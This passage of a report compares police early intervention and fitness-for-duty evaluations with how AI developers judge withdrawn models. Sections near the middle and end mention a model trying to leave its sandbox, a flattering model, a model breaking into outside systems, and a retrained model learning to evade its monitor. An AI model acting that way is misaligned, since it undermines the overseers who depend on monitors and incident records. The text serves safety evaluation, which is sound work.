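The researchers counted on-duty misconduct, such as excessive force or wrongful arrest, only when investigators had upheld the complaint, which police call a sustained complaint. Given one officer who went on to offend and one who did not, the model scored the offender higher about 75% of the time. For off-duty misconduct, such as domestic violence or drunkenness, they counted every complaint, and the figure was about 68%.

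Over two years, 1.9% of officers had a sustained on-duty complaint. Among the 1% with the highest scores, about 120 officers a year, 12.3% did. These officers were more than six times as likely as the average officer to have a sustained complaint, yet about 105 of the 120 had none. *Understanding and Improving Early Intervention Systems* (2024), Stoddard and colleagues' summary of the Crime Lab's work on records from 2008 to 2020, reports that the top 2% accounted for 10% of on-duty misconduct. Most misconduct came from the much larger group of officers whose individual risk was fairly low.

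The table compares these results with the invented example. Some of the percentages follow by arithmetic from the published ones.

| System | Officers who offend | Officers flagged | Offenders caught | Flags that are correct | Unflagged officers who offend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 3% | 11.5% | 60% | 16% | 1.4% |
| Charlotte, old thresholds | 5.5% | 44% | 52% | 6% | 4.8% |
| Charlotte, new model | 5.5% | 31% | 58% | 10% | 3.4% |
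| Chicago model, top 5% flagged | 1.9% | 5% | 22% | about 8% | about 1.6% |

Chicago's model catches a smaller share of offenders than Charlotte's mainly because it flags far fewer people. The share of unflagged officers who offend matters most when deciding whether to return a system to deployment, because it shows how much a clean result lowers the risk. In Chicago, learning that an officer was outside the top 5% lowered the estimated chance of misconduct only from 1.9% to about 1.6%, which offers very little reassurance.

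In *Evaluating the effectiveness of a police department's early intervention system*, James, James and Dotson (2021) compared how flagged and unflagged officers performed in everyday encounters with the public. They drew 1,000 reports of these encounters at random, half from each group, and scored the officers' performance without knowing which group a report came from. Only 667 reports contained enough information to score. Flagged officers averaged 80.63% and unflagged officers 80.27%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

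James and colleagues concluded that the department's thresholds were not working. That may be right, but a random sample of reports is a poor way to find rare, serious misconduct. An officer who handles 199 encounters well and assaults someone in the 200th will still have a good average.

### What the records leave out

All these systems rely on recorded misconduct, which includes only what somebody reported and the department logged. Systems that count only proven cases also leave out complaints that investigators did not sustain. Chicago received an average of 2,915 on-duty complaints a year between 2010 and 2018 and sustained 3.1% of them, or about 90. The others were not necessarily false. To sustain a complaint of excessive force, for example, investigators have to show that the officer probably used force and that it was excessive in the circumstances.

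Stoddard and colleagues considered whether a model trained on such records might be predicting influence rather than misconduct. If well-connected officers avoid findings against them, the model will learn to score them as safe. Chicago investigators began sustaining a larger share of complaints in 2017, which made it possible to check. The increase probably happened because officers had begun wearing body cameras and the city had overhauled the agency that investigates complaints.

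The researchers trained one model on records from before the change and another on records from after it, then tested both on the later period. Of the officers whom only the later model flagged, 22.1% went on to offend, compared with 6% of those whom only the earlier model flagged and 2.9% of all officers. The earlier model did better than chance, but it missed some of the riskiest officers because its records were poor.

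Counting unproven complaints improved prediction. Stoddard and colleagues compared two ways of flagging about 7% of Chicago's officers. One flagged every officer with a sustained complaint in the past five years, and the other flagged the same number of officers with the most complaints, sustained or not. About 3% of the first group had a later sustained complaint, against 5% of the second. They found the same pattern in public data from New York, and their advice is to "focus on patterns, not events". Rozema and Schanzenbach (2019), in *Good Cop, Bad Cop*, found that civilian allegations in Chicago also predicted civil rights lawsuits, especially for the worst officers, so the link does not depend on the complaints system alone.

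A department can get much of the benefit of a full predictive model by counting complaints over the past two years and flagging the officers with the most. In Chicago, this method caught about a quarter fewer on-duty offenders than the full model when each flagged 5% of officers. Stoddard and colleagues estimate that it costs around $500,000 to set up, compared with up to $5 million for the full model. It also suits small departments, which have too few records to train a good model. Its drawback is that some officers will unfairly get extra scrutiny over things they never did.

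An officer who makes many arrests in a violent district also has more chances to use force and draw complaints than one at a desk. But activity and assignment explained only 41% of the variation in Chicago's on-duty risk scores. When Stoddard and colleagues adjusted the scores for both, the model still flagged 70% of the same officers, and where the two versions disagreed, the unadjusted one predicted better. Northwestern IPR's *Predicting Police Misconduct* (2018), a brief on Schanzenbach's research, reports that the number of allegations against officers did not change when they switched districts. At least some of the risk therefore seems to depend on the officer rather than the assignment.

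However, circumstances may be a better guide to when an officer's work will go wrong. Carton and colleagues also tried to predict which dispatches would end in an adverse event. Only about 1 in 10,000 did, so they built a sample in which 10% did. Without details of the call itself, such as the officer's travel time, the model did no better than guessing. Its accuracy on this sample would not hold on real dispatches, where adverse events are much rarer.

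Biased reporting is harder to rule out. Chicago's off-duty model flagged Black officers more often than white or Hispanic officers. Flagged officers in each group drew off-duty complaints at roughly the same rate, so the model passed a common test of fairness. But if people complain more readily about Black officers, that bias affects both the prediction and the outcome, and the model can still pass. Investigators sustained off-duty complaints against flagged Black and white officers at almost the same rate, which is some evidence against biased reporting. Stoddard and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot settle the question with their data.

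### When nobody acts on a flag

Parascandola (2023), in *NYPD program aimed at predicting which cops will misbehave flags 1,132 officers*, reported that New York had retrained, reassigned, more closely supervised or taken some other measure with 225 of the officers flagged since August 2020, about a fifth. The share was low because 608 of the flags came from prosecutors' decisions not to pursue cases, which often had nothing to do with the officer. Prosecutors had stopped charging people for some minor offences, such as fare evasion, while police kept arresting them. Critics said the programme had flagged too few officers.

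The NYPD rarely acted on these flags. In the last quarter of 2021, it acted on none of the 120 officers it had flagged only for declined prosecutions. In early 2023, it acted on 8 of 266, according to its *Early Intervention Program First Quarter Summary 2023*. By contrast, it acted on all 11 officers whose testimony a judge had found not credible, according to *Early Intervention Program Fourth Quarter Summary 2022* (Pontillo, 2023).

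The committee ordered a measure for 22% of all the officers it reviewed in 2023 and 19% in 2024, according to the NYPD's *Early Intervention Program 2023 Annual Public Progress Report* and its 2024 edition. In 2025 the share rose to 43%. Over the same year, flags for declined prosecutions fell from 248 to 107, while flags for allegations of biased policing rose from 55 to 326. The committee had acted on a third of the bias flags in early 2023, so the change in the mix of flags probably explains part of the rise.

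Other cities have also taken little or no action on most flags. Worden and colleagues describe a review of 748 alerts in Los Angeles over four months. Supervisors took no action on 70% of them. In Denver, officers reached a threshold 232 times in nearly three years. The review board took no action in half of those cases and required a formal improvement plan in only two.

If about nine flags in ten are false, careful reviewers should clear most of the officers they see, so these figures don't necessarily show neglect. But reviewers protecting their subordinates, a danger Worden and colleagues raise, would produce the same figures. A department can distinguish careful review from neglect or protection only by tracking the officers it cleared.

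In New York, the committee took no action on 307 officers in the first quarter of 2023, and 80 of them (26%) later became the subject of a new internal investigation. So did 13 (24%) of the 55 officers for whom it ordered a measure. Either the committee could not tell which officers were riskier, or its measures brought a riskier group down to the level of the rest. Testing whether such measures change behaviour requires a proper comparison group.

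### What carries over to AI models

Unproven complaints help to predict proven ones, which is the most useful finding for AI developers. A developer that counts only confirmed harm will discard most of its warning signs. It should also record unconfirmed user reports and near misses, such as a blocked attempt to leave a sandbox. OpenAI had warnings before both the GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face break-in, but such signs are easy to pick out afterwards. To know how well they predict incidents, a developer would also have to count the similar signs that no incident followed.

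The Chicago percentages do not apply to AI systems. Stoddard and colleagues could compare more than 12,000 officers doing broadly similar work, while a developer has only a few withdrawn models, which differ from one another. That is too few to train a predictor of recurrence, so developers, like small police departments, will have to rely on simple counts.

Those counts will also have gaps. Users liked GPT-4o's flattery, so few of them had reason to complain about it, and someone who gets a model's help with a crime will not report it. User reports may therefore be low only because the people who saw the fault did not mind it. Staff may also log fewer near misses if they know a certain number will trigger a pause, much as police officers can stay under a threshold by not reporting what they did. Automatic logs that the team running the model cannot edit would reduce this problem.

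Developers also have more reason than police departments to adjust for activity. The adjustment did not help in Chicago, but a model's workload can change far more than an officer's. If a developer returns a model to 1% of its former users, it should expect about 1% as many incident reports even if the repair did nothing. The developer therefore needs to compare failures per session before and after the repair, on similar tasks and with similar permissions. The Charlotte dispatch results are a reason to record the tasks and permissions in detail, since a model that behaves well on easy tasks may still fail on hard ones.

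The total number of failures still matters because each one harms people. If a repair halves the failure rate and use then grows fourfold, the number of failures doubles. A developer can judge from the rate whether the repair worked, but needs the total to decide whether the result is acceptable.

False alarms are potentially a much bigger problem for AI than for the police. Suppose again that a model answers 50 million requests a day and fails on one in a million. A monitor that catches 90% of these failures and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other requests will raise 45 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones every day. No team of people could investigate them all, and staff who find that almost every alarm is false will probably start dismissing them. The Council on Criminal Justice advises police departments to set thresholds according to how many officers they can properly help. A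 developer could also have a second automated check sort the alarms before a person sees them, but this helps only if the second check does not make the same mistakes as the first.

Each alarm also needs someone responsible for it and a rule for what happens if nobody responds. In a typical police system, a flagged officer keeps working unless somebody decides otherwise. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious security alarms makes a pause the default. This is practical only if the alarms are rarely false. With 50,000 false alarms a day, the model would hardly ever run, and staff would be under pressure to clear alarms without checking them.

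## Did behaviour improve after police departments intervened?

Police departments flag officers to change their behaviour, usually through a talk with a supervisor or extra training. In the earliest studies, complaints against flagged officers fell by about two-thirds after the intervention. Later studies with better comparisons found no such effect on complaints, which suggests that much of the early improvement would have happened anyway. A developer that sees fewer incidents after repairing a model also has to work out whether the repair caused the drop.

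### Large falls in three cities

*Responding to the Problem Police Officer* (Walker, Alpert and Kenney, 2000) compared officers' records before and after their departments intervened in Miami-Dade, Minneapolis and New Orleans. In Miami-Dade and Minneapolis, the intervention was mainly an informal talk with the officer's supervisor. New Orleans sent officers to a two-day (later four-day) class on conflict, stress and making arrests. Supervisors then had to observe each officer at work and fill in an evaluation every two weeks for six months.

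In Minneapolis, the system flagged 29 of the 107 officers studied, all hired in 1991 or 1992. Those 29 averaged 1.95 complaints per year on patrol before the intervention and 0.65 afterwards, a fall of 67%. The New Orleans records covered 27 officers for two years before the class and two years after it. Their average complaints fell by 62%, from 1.66 a year to 0.63. (The study's totals for these officers, 100 complaints before and 34 after, imply a fall of 66%.) In Miami-Dade, 27 of the 28 flagged officers had at least one use-of-force report before the intervention, and 14 had one afterwards.

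*Early Warning Systems* (Walker, Alpert and Kenney, 2001), a shorter account for the US Department of Justice, said that the systems appeared to have a "dramatic effect". According to a background paper for the Council on Criminal Justice, the study played a key role in the systems' spread across the country.

However, the study had no comparison group of similar officers whom the departments had flagged and then left alone. Unflagged officers in Minneapolis averaged only 0.45 complaints a year, so they had much less room to improve. They did help test whether a stricter police chief, appointed in 1995, had instead improved everyone's behaviour. Complaints against them rose from 106 before 1995 to 123 afterwards, so there was no general decline. But the chief may have changed mainly the worst officers, a possibility that Walker and colleagues themselves raised about the reforms in New Orleans.

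Some officers may also have received little intervention. The Minneapolis system stopped working for more than a year, the department stopped requiring supervisors to document their talks, and one sergeant the researchers interviewed did not know the system existed. In Miami-Dade, the department had counselled only 19 of the 28 flagged officers. Yet complaints fell about as much in Minneapolis as in New Orleans, which had a far more demanding programme.

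Studies elsewhere found falls of a similar size. The Council on Criminal Justice cites falls in complaints of 71.1% among 44 Australian officers and 72.5% among 526 in New Zealand, again without a proper comparison group. If the interventions caused the falls, one would expect a class followed by six months of observation to do more than an informal talk that may not have taken place. The programmes differed in what they did, but they all selected officers whose recent records were bad.

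### Regression to the mean

An unusually bad record tends to be followed by a better one even if nobody intervenes, which is called regression to the mean. The number of complaints an officer gets in a year depends partly on the officer's conduct and partly on luck, such as whom the officer met and whether those people complained. Officers who reach a complaint threshold have often had bad luck as well as behaved badly, and their luck will probably be closer to normal the next year.

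Suppose, with invented numbers, that a department's officers average one complaint a year but differ in their underlying rates. The rates follow a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 1, so most officers have a low rate and a few have a high one. An officer's actual count then varies randomly around that officer's own rate, following a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events. The best estimate of an officer's complaints next year combines the officer's record with what is known about the whole department:

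(shape + complaints) ÷ (rate + years observed)

If an officer has four complaints this year, the department should expect (1 + 4) ÷ (1 + 1) = 2.5 next year, or 37.5% fewer, even if it does not intervene.

If the department has 1,000 officers and flags everyone with three or more complaints, the same model gives these results:

| Group | Officers | Complaints this year | Expected complaints next year |
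|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 125 | 500 | about 312 |
| Not flagged | 875 | 500 | about 688 |
| Whole department | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

No officer's conduct has changed, and the department can expect as many complaints as before. But a researcher who followed only the flagged officers would see complaints against them fall by more than a third and might credit the training.

The size of the fall depends on how much officers' underlying rates differ. If they were all the same, we would expect the officer with four complaints to drop back to one. It also depends on how long the department watches before it flags someone, because luck matters more over a short period. Minneapolis at one time flagged officers with two complaints in a quarter. In the invented department, such an officer has an expected rate of (1 + 2) ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 2.4 complaints a year, or 0.6 a quarter, which is 70% below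 the two that triggered the flag.

The real studies compared periods longer than a quarter, so regression probably accounts for less than 70% in them. Estimating how much less would require knowing how widely the officers' underlying rates varied.

Walker and colleagues tried to deal with this problem. They reasoned that if flagged officers had only been unlucky, their full records would resemble their colleagues'. The flagged officers' records were substantially worse, which the researchers took as evidence against regression to the mean. But an officer can be worse than average and still have had an unusually bad year. The officer in the example should get 2.5 times the average number of complaints next year and will still appear to have improved. The full records also included the complaints that had led to the flags.

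Evaluators can account for regression to the mean by comparing officers who receive the intervention with officers who have equally bad records but don't receive it. Regression should affect both groups equally, so any remaining difference is more likely to come from the intervention. New Orleans could have done this with little extra effort. It kept most classes to five or six officers and had to wait for places at its training centre, so it could have chosen at random who went first and used those still waiting as the comparison group.

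### Studies with better comparisons

Shjarback (2015), as summarised by the Council on Criminal Justice, studied whole departments instead of flagged officers. In 94 agencies that had adopted a system between 2003 and 2007, the average rate of public complaints about force did not change significantly. Counting complaints against all officers avoids the regression to the mean that comes from selecting officers with bad records. But the study did not control for other changes over the same years, which could have hidden a real benefit. Some of the agencies may also not have had a system at all, since Walker and colleagues knew of departments that claimed to have one but did not.

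*Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Police Early Intervention System*, by Katz, Cheon, Freemon and Wallace, tested both the flags and the results of the system in Phoenix, using records of more than 2,000 officers from 2016 to 2020. It found no significant fall in problem behaviour after the system began. The study used an interrupted time series, which checks whether the level or trend of an outcome changes when a programme begins. This is better than a simple before-and-after comparison because it accounts for any existing trend, but another change at the same time could still affect the result.

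None of Phoenix's thresholds had a predictive validity above 4%, so the department was probably intervening mostly with the wrong officers, and even a good intervention would have achieved little. The study is therefore evidence against the Phoenix system as a whole, but it does not show that the interventions would fail with officers who needed them.

A system that works may have too small an effect to show up in a department's totals. In Chicago, the riskiest 2% of officers accounted for 10% of on-duty misconduct. If a department flagged exactly those officers and halved their misconduct, its total would fall by only 5%, a drop that normal year-to-year variation could easily hide. Studies that compare individual officers are more likely to detect such an effect.

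Kim, Worden and colleagues noted that five of the six earlier evaluations reported favourable results, and that these five had fairly weak designs. Those evaluations either had no comparison group or used one that differed from the flagged officers in important ways, and they did not account for how active the officers were.

In *Intervention With Problem Officers*, Worden, Kim and colleagues (2013) studied 118 officers whose department had sent them to a course on dealing with the public, and matched them with 118 who had not attended. Complaints and uses of force changed by very similar amounts in both groups. According to the Council on Criminal Justice, formal complaints fell significantly in each. Without the comparison group, the course would therefore have appeared to work.

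The trained officers also made fewer arrests than the matched group after the course, including fewer on their own initiative. If they were doing less police work and complaints against them fell no further than in the matched group, their complaints per arrest may have risen by comparison. The groups could have differed in ways the records did not show, and with 118 officers in each, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but a benefit anywhere near two-thirds should have been visible.

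The most rigorous test was a randomised trial in Seattle. Officers were randomly assigned to receive the intervention, so regression to the mean should have affected both groups equally. Supervisors talked through a recent incident with the officer and asked what the officer had been thinking at each point. The Council on Criminal Justice reports that complaints did not differ between the groups, but coached officers made 25% fewer arrests per incident at first and 12% fewer several weeks later. Their use of force fell by between 15% and 50%.

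This trial is the best evidence that an intervention can change what officers do. It also shows that use of force can change without a matching change in complaints. However, the officers were selected using a risk score based on crime in the area they patrolled and their recent sick days, overtime and second jobs, not for misconduct. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for coaching officers in demanding conditions than for retraining officers with a record of abuse.

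### Other ways a record can improve

Officers can also avoid complaints by doing less. Walker and colleagues observed a class in New Orleans where several officers said they would no longer work as hard. One said, "I'm going to stop working", and added that if he heard a shooting, he would head in the other direction. The researchers could not check whether officers slowed down, because none of the three departments had usable past records of arrests and stops. They found that five of the six most active ticket writers in the New Orleans traffic unit in 1998 had taken the class at some point, so it had not made everyone passive.

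Another officer in the class argued that an officer who makes ten stops and gets two complaints is a bigger problem than one who makes 150 and gets three. The first officer's complaint rate is 20% and the second's is 2%, but only the second would reach a threshold of three complaints.

Reassignment can have the same effect, since an officer who moves from patrol to a desk meets fewer people who might complain. In Minneapolis, the researchers allowed for this by counting complaints per year on patrol, but that does not adjust for a move from a violent district to a quiet one. Officers may also leave, and if the worst ones drop out of a study, the average improves even if nobody who stays behaves better. The New Orleans results exclude four officers because they had resigned, been dismissed or had their training postponed.

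A department may also hear about less of the misconduct that takes place. A community activist in New Orleans told the researchers that few people there complained about the police, out of fear and fatalism. One officer had arranged the murder of a woman who had complained about him. A more open complaints process, by contrast, can raise the number of complaints even while policing improves. Officers usually write their own use-of-force reports, and Walker and colleagues doubted that they always file one when there is no witness and no arrest.

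Finally, a department may measure the wrong thing. New Orleans selected some officers because of shootings, uses of force or suspects resisting arrest, but afterwards counted only complaints. An officer flagged for using force could keep using just as much and still appear to have improved if complaints fell.

A better test of an intervention is whether the behaviour that needed correcting has changed. Police Chief Magazine's *Building Better Early Intervention Systems* describes a Charlotte officer whom an early intervention system had flagged for an unusually high number of injuries. A supervisor found that the officer was using force at the right times but performing takedowns incorrectly, and ordered a refresher course. Injuries from the officer's arrests then "plummeted". Some of that fall may have been regression to the mean, but the department had identified a specific fault and could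 check whether it was gone by watching the officer perform takedowns.

### What a fall in AI incidents can mean

A fall in incidents after a developer repairs a model may also be due to chance. Developers tend to withdraw a model just after something has gone wrong, so the period before the repair usually includes an incident. If a model causes a serious incident once every ten weeks on average, and the developer returns it with a repair that does nothing, there is still about a 67% chance that the next four weeks will pass without a serious incident. Regression to the mean is also likely if a developer tracks dozens of kinds of misbehaviour and works on whichever got worse last month, because some of those increases will have been random.

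Counting incidents per task corrects for lower use, but restrictions can also make the tasks safer. A model that returns without internet access will break into fewer outside systems, whatever its retraining achieved. This makes the model safer while the restriction lasts, but the drop in incidents gives the developer little evidence that the restriction can be lifted safely.

A model that refuses tasks is the closest parallel to an officer who stops working. Suppose the old version of a model attempts 1,000 tasks and does something harmful in 20 of them. The repaired version refuses 500 of the same tasks and does something harmful in 10 of the rest. The number of harmful tasks has halved, but the rate is still 2% of attempted tasks, as expected if the model had refused tasks at random. If it had learned to recognise and refuse the dangerous tasks, harm would have fallen by more than half.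 As with the Seattle arrests, doing less can be an improvement, depending on which tasks the model stops doing.

Weaker detection can make a model look safer without preventing any harm. If a monitor used to catch 80% of failures and now catches 40%, the developer will record half as many even if the model fails as often as before. Detection could weaken because the repaired model explains its reasoning less clearly, or because retraining taught it to avoid whatever the monitor looks for. The people who reported most of the problems may also have stopped using the model.

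Developers can test most of these explanations by running the old and repaired versions on the same tasks in a closed environment, with the same tools, permissions and monitoring. They should record how many tasks each version attempts, refuses and completes, and how often it does harm. Reviewers should judge the harm without knowing which version caused it, just as James and colleagues scored police reports without knowing which officers the system had flagged. Developers can check detection by planting known failures in the records from both versions and measuring what share the monitor finds.

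Developers have to rerun the old version even when the tasks come from its own recorded failures, because it may not fail on all of them again. Suppose a developer collects 200 sessions in which the model misbehaved and replays them with both versions. If the old version misbehaves in 80 and the repaired version in 40, the repair has halved the failure rate. Comparing the 40 with the original 200 would overstate the reduction as 80%. The comparison should also include tasks that played no part in designing the repair.

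If the developer has also added a new safeguard, it can test both the old and repaired models with and without the safeguard. This would show how much of the improvement came from retraining and how much protection would be left if the safeguard failed.

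## Fitness-for-duty evaluations and how they fail

A police department can order a fitness-for-duty evaluation by a psychologist or psychiatrist if a supervisor suspects that a psychological problem lies behind an officer's behaviour. This is probably the police procedure closest to testing a withdrawn AI system before its return. There is very little evidence on how often examiners are right, and the best-documented failures had more to do with what the examiner knew and who was paying than with the tests.

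### One evaluation from start to finish

The International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP) publishes the *Psychological Fitness-for-Duty Evaluation Guidelines*, written by its police psychologists. This account follows the 2013 version, which IACP revised in 2018 and 2024. Departments don't have to follow the guidelines.

Suppose a patrol officer has screamed at members of the public twice in a month and has told a colleague about not sleeping. Before ordering an evaluation, the department needs objective evidence that the officer may be unable to work safely or effectively, and a reasonable basis for thinking that the cause may be psychological. The evidence can come from direct observation or a credible report, but not from speculation. Police Chief Magazine's *The Role of Psychological Fitness-for-Duty Evaluations in Law Enforcement* lists typical warning signs, including excessive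 force, domestic violence, substance abuse, suicide attempts and uncharacteristic irritability. If the officer is merely careless or dishonest, training or discipline may be the better response.

The department then chooses an examiner. IACP recommends a licensed psychologist or psychiatrist who has experience with police and knows what the officer's job involves. Examiners should refuse the work if they have treated the officer, know the officer socially or have a financial interest that could affect their judgement. If they cannot avoid a conflict, or think it trivial, they should disclose it and get everyone's consent.

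The department sends the examiner a written account of the evidence and the questions it wants answered. The examiner usually also needs the officer's performance reviews, complaints, uses of force, disciplinary record, earlier psychological evaluations and relevant medical records. If the department withholds some of these, the examiner has to decide whether to go ahead without them and should explain in the report how the gaps limit the findings.

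The officer must consent to the evaluation, although refusing can lead to dismissal. *Issues in the Law Enforcement Fitness-For-Duty Evaluation* (Rostow and Davis, 2010) distinguishes these evaluations from ordinary clinical ones because the person being examined did not ask for them. An officer who wants to keep a job may not have the same reason to be candid as a patient who wants help.

The examiner interviews the officer, assesses their mental state and usually gives psychological tests. The examiner may also talk to colleagues or relatives, or consult a specialist. IACP advises weighting each source by its known reliability, so an officer's calm during an hour-long interview should not automatically outweigh a long record of complaints.

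Finally, the examiner reports whether the officer is currently fit for unrestricted duty. If not, the report should describe what the officer cannot do, and it may suggest restrictions or treatment. The department makes the employment decision. For example, if the examiner advises that the officer should not carry a gun, the department decides whether it can reasonably offer a post without one.

The finding describes the officer on the day of the examination. A department can ask the examiner to reconsider if new information appears, and an officer found unfit can seek another evaluation after recovering. The 2013 guidelines set no expiry date for a finding of fitness.

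### How often are examiners right?

To learn whether examiners' findings predict officers' conduct, researchers would have to follow officers for several years after their evaluations and compare the findings with what the officers did. Such studies are hard to find. The police research includes narrower work, such as *Law Enforcement Officer Seniority and PAI Variables in Psychological Fitness for Duty* (Caillouet, Rostow and Davis, 2004), which related officers' scores on a personality test to their seniority.

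Research on doctors has the same gap. *Empirical findings of fitness-for-duty evaluations* (Reich, Kelly and colleagues, 2018) reviewed studies of doctors and medical students. Most of them counted referrals, described diagnoses or looked for predictors of later discipline. The review includes 381 doctors evaluated at Vanderbilt. Those with a psychiatric diagnosis were less likely to be found fit, and those referred for disruptive behaviour were less likely to be found unfit than those referred for problems such as substance use. These findings don't show whether the examiners' decisions were correct.

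The review contains some evidence for relying on records. In one study, doctors disciplined by medical boards had about three times the odds of having behaved unprofessionally at medical school, compared with other graduates. This finding doesn't show how well an interview predicts misconduct, but it is a good reason for an examiner to insist on seeing the file.

Outcome studies are rare partly because departments act on examiners' findings. Suppose examiners assess 100 officers, clear 60 and find 40 unfit. Six of the 60, or 10%, later offend. The department removes the other 40, so nobody learns whether they would have offended. If 4 of them would have, that is also 10%, and the examiners did no better than chance. If 20 would have, the examiners identified most of the officers who would offend, but also found 20 unfit who would not have. The department's records would be the same in both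 cases.

In a lawsuit against the city of Grand Rapids, Michigan, the psychologist who had examined the officers testified that about 75% of officers who undergo this type of fitness-for-duty evaluation are found unfit. If that rate is typical, the outcome is unknown for three in four officers evaluated.

Agreement between examiners is easier to measure. Palo Alto University summarises a study of mental health evaluations for the courts, in which independent evaluators reached total agreement on diagnoses less than 20% of the time. Agreement might be higher in fitness evaluations, since two examiners can disagree about an officer's diagnosis and still agree that the officer should not carry a gun. But agreement would not prove that they were right, because both could believe the same lie.

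Courts have had to deal with disagreements between evaluators. AELE, a legal centre for law enforcement, summarised one ruling as "Twelve different psychologists can give twelve different opinions" about an officer's fitness. In another case, doctors disagreed about whether an officer in Troy, Michigan, could return to work after brain surgery. Courthouse News reported that a divided appeals court sided with the city, largely because the officer's own conduct supported the city's concerns. One judge dissented, finding the medical evidence unclear.

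### What people hide from an employer

*Mental health screening amongst police officers* (Marshall, Milligan-Saville and colleagues, 2021) measured how much officers conceal from their employer. Ninety Australian officers answered the same questions about their mental health twice, first for their employer and then, within six weeks, for university researchers who promised confidentiality. The officers told their employer about only 76.3% of the symptoms they reported to the researchers. Disclosure fell from 84% among the third of officers with the mildest symptoms to 70% among the third with the most severe.

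Some of that difference may be regression to the mean, if the researchers grouped officers by their confidential answers. The employer's survey always came first, and answering it may have made officers more aware of their symptoms. But neither problem easily explains why constables disclosed 65% of their symptoms while inspectors and superintendents, whose jobs are probably more secure, disclosed 82%.

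Marshall and colleagues argue that lowering the score that counts as a warning would not solve the problem. It might catch some officers who play down their symptoms, but it would miss anyone who hid them completely. The survey was voluntary and came with an offer of counselling, so officers had less reason to hide symptoms than they would if their jobs depended on the answers.

Psychological tests can detect some concealment. The MMPI-2-RF, a personality questionnaire, includes scales that detect people who present themselves as implausibly healthy. In *Clinical Consultation in the Workplace*, these scales identified 15% of patients assessed by their employer's psychologist as under-reporting problems, about five times the rate among ordinary outpatients. The true share could be higher, because the scales may miss some people who under-report.

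According to Police Chief Magazine's *Psychological Fitness-for-Duty Evaluations*, officers typically expect an evaluation to end their careers, partly because some believe that departments use it to get rid of people. Some departments have given officers reason to believe this.

### Evaluations used against unwanted officers

Two women in the Grand Rapids police sued the city for sex discrimination. At a hearing, one of them, Denhof, described an attempted break-in at her home. She had loaded her handgun in case it happened again, and had told a colleague to spread the word that she would kill anyone who came into her house. She later explained that she meant intruders. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Denhof v. Grand Rapids*, the police chief wrote to the department's usual psychologist ten days after the hearing ended to ask whether Denhof should have a fitness evaluation.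 Both women lost their jobs after unfavourable evaluations.

A jury awarded the women $5 million, but the trial judge threw out the verdict. The women won on appeal in *Denhof v. Grand Rapids* (FindLaw, 2007), although the court allowed a reduction in damages. The court held that a reasonable jury could conclude that the city was retaliating against them and had not reasonably relied on the psychologist's advice. The IACP guidelines note that the psychologist had formed an adverse opinion before examining the women, and that the chief knew this. The chief therefore could not defend the decision as honest reliance on an expert.

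A remark about killing people is a plausible reason for concern, and a department that ignored it might have faced a different lawsuit. But an examination can resolve that concern only if the examiner is willing to find the officer fit.

Nobody knows how common such misuse is, because only some cases reach court and not all of those succeed. In one case AELE describes, a fired deputy claimed retaliation for protected speech, but the court accepted the fitness examination as a genuine reason for dismissing him. But Police Chief Magazine's *Current Trends in Psychological Fitness for Duty Evaluations* acknowledges a "harmful legacy" of evaluations that departments "weaponized" to remove officers. It urges psychologists to try to restore unfit officers to full duty where possible.

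One protection is to let the officer challenge the evidence. VanDercar and Bruce describe the case of Roberto Ramirez, a US customs officer whose agency removed him after three fitness evaluations. In 2020, an appeals court recognised his right to review and challenge the psychological assessments behind the decision. This right gives examiners a strong reason to be careful, because a hostile expert may read the raw results.

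The examiner's independence is harder to secure. IACP's rules on conflicts of interest cover financial interests in general terms, but the department still normally chooses the examiner. An examiner who depends on a department for regular work may learn which findings it prefers and provide them, either by finding an unpopular officer unfit or by clearing a popular one whom the department wants back on patrol.

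### A clean result from half a file

Schmidt (2006), in *Legal Update for Police Psychologists 2006*, describes a case in Newark, New Jersey, in which an examiner wrongly cleared an officer because the department had sent too little information. When the officer first applied to the police in 1985, a psychologist found signs of impulsivity and aggressiveness, warned that he could be a danger to the community and firmly advised against hiring him. He passed a second psychological examination, and the department eventually hired him.

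In 1994, prosecutors charged the officer with sexual assault and kidnapping. He was acquitted and returned to work in 1995. After a later complaint of spousal abuse, the department sent him for a fitness evaluation. As usual, it told the psychologist only the reason for the referral and did not supply his disciplinary file or earlier evaluations. He passed. In 1997 he punched an inmate, choked him and threw him to the ground.

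The psychologist later said that, given the full history, they would instead have recommended a desk job away from the public, at least six months of counselling and then another evaluation. The 1985 warning was specific enough that any careful examiner would have wanted to see it, even though the psychologist was speaking with hindsight after an assault. The appeals court upheld the verdict against the city, reasoning that a jury could find that the city's evaluation policy showed deliberate indifference to public safety.

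### Germanwings

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf waited until the captain left the cockpit, kept the door locked and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Six years earlier, he had lost his medical certificate because of severe depression and then regained it. The *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, describes how the system for checking his fitness missed a relapse.

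Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot who deliberately crashed Germanwings Flight 9525 in 2015, first had depression in August 2008, shortly before he started pilot training. He had suicidal thoughts during it. In April 2009 Lufthansa's aeromedical centre declined to revalidate his medical certificate. On 10 July his own psychiatrist reported that he was "entirely healthy". The centre still refused him on 14 July, but the next day a psychiatrist working for it recommended a certificate, relying on reports from the people who had treated him. He received it on 28 July. He had taken antidepressants until that month, and his psychotherapy continued until October. BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, concluded that the interval may have been too short to confirm that he was stable.

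The certificate would become invalid if the depression returned, but nobody was responsible for checking whether it had. The certificate did not require psychiatric examinations or more frequent check-ups. Between 2010 and 2014 he passed seven more medical examinations, in which aviation doctors who knew his history talked to him and observed his behaviour, but no psychiatrist or psychologist took part.

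The US aviation authority also approved him for a lower class of certificate in 2010. It had first refused, then accepted translated reports from his psychiatrist and psychotherapist. Its approval rested on much the same evidence as the earlier approval, so it was less of a second opinion than it appeared.

The Germanwings co-pilot had his last medical examination in July 2014, and his certificate was valid until August 2015. In December 2014 he began seeing doctors about his vision and sleep. Eye specialists found no physical cause. In February 2015 a doctor referred him for psychiatric treatment, and on 10 March the same doctor suspected psychosis and recommended a psychiatric hospital. His psychiatrist prescribed antidepressants and sleeping pills. Doctors signed him off work several times, but three of the sick notes never reached Germanwings, including one that covered the day of the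 crash.

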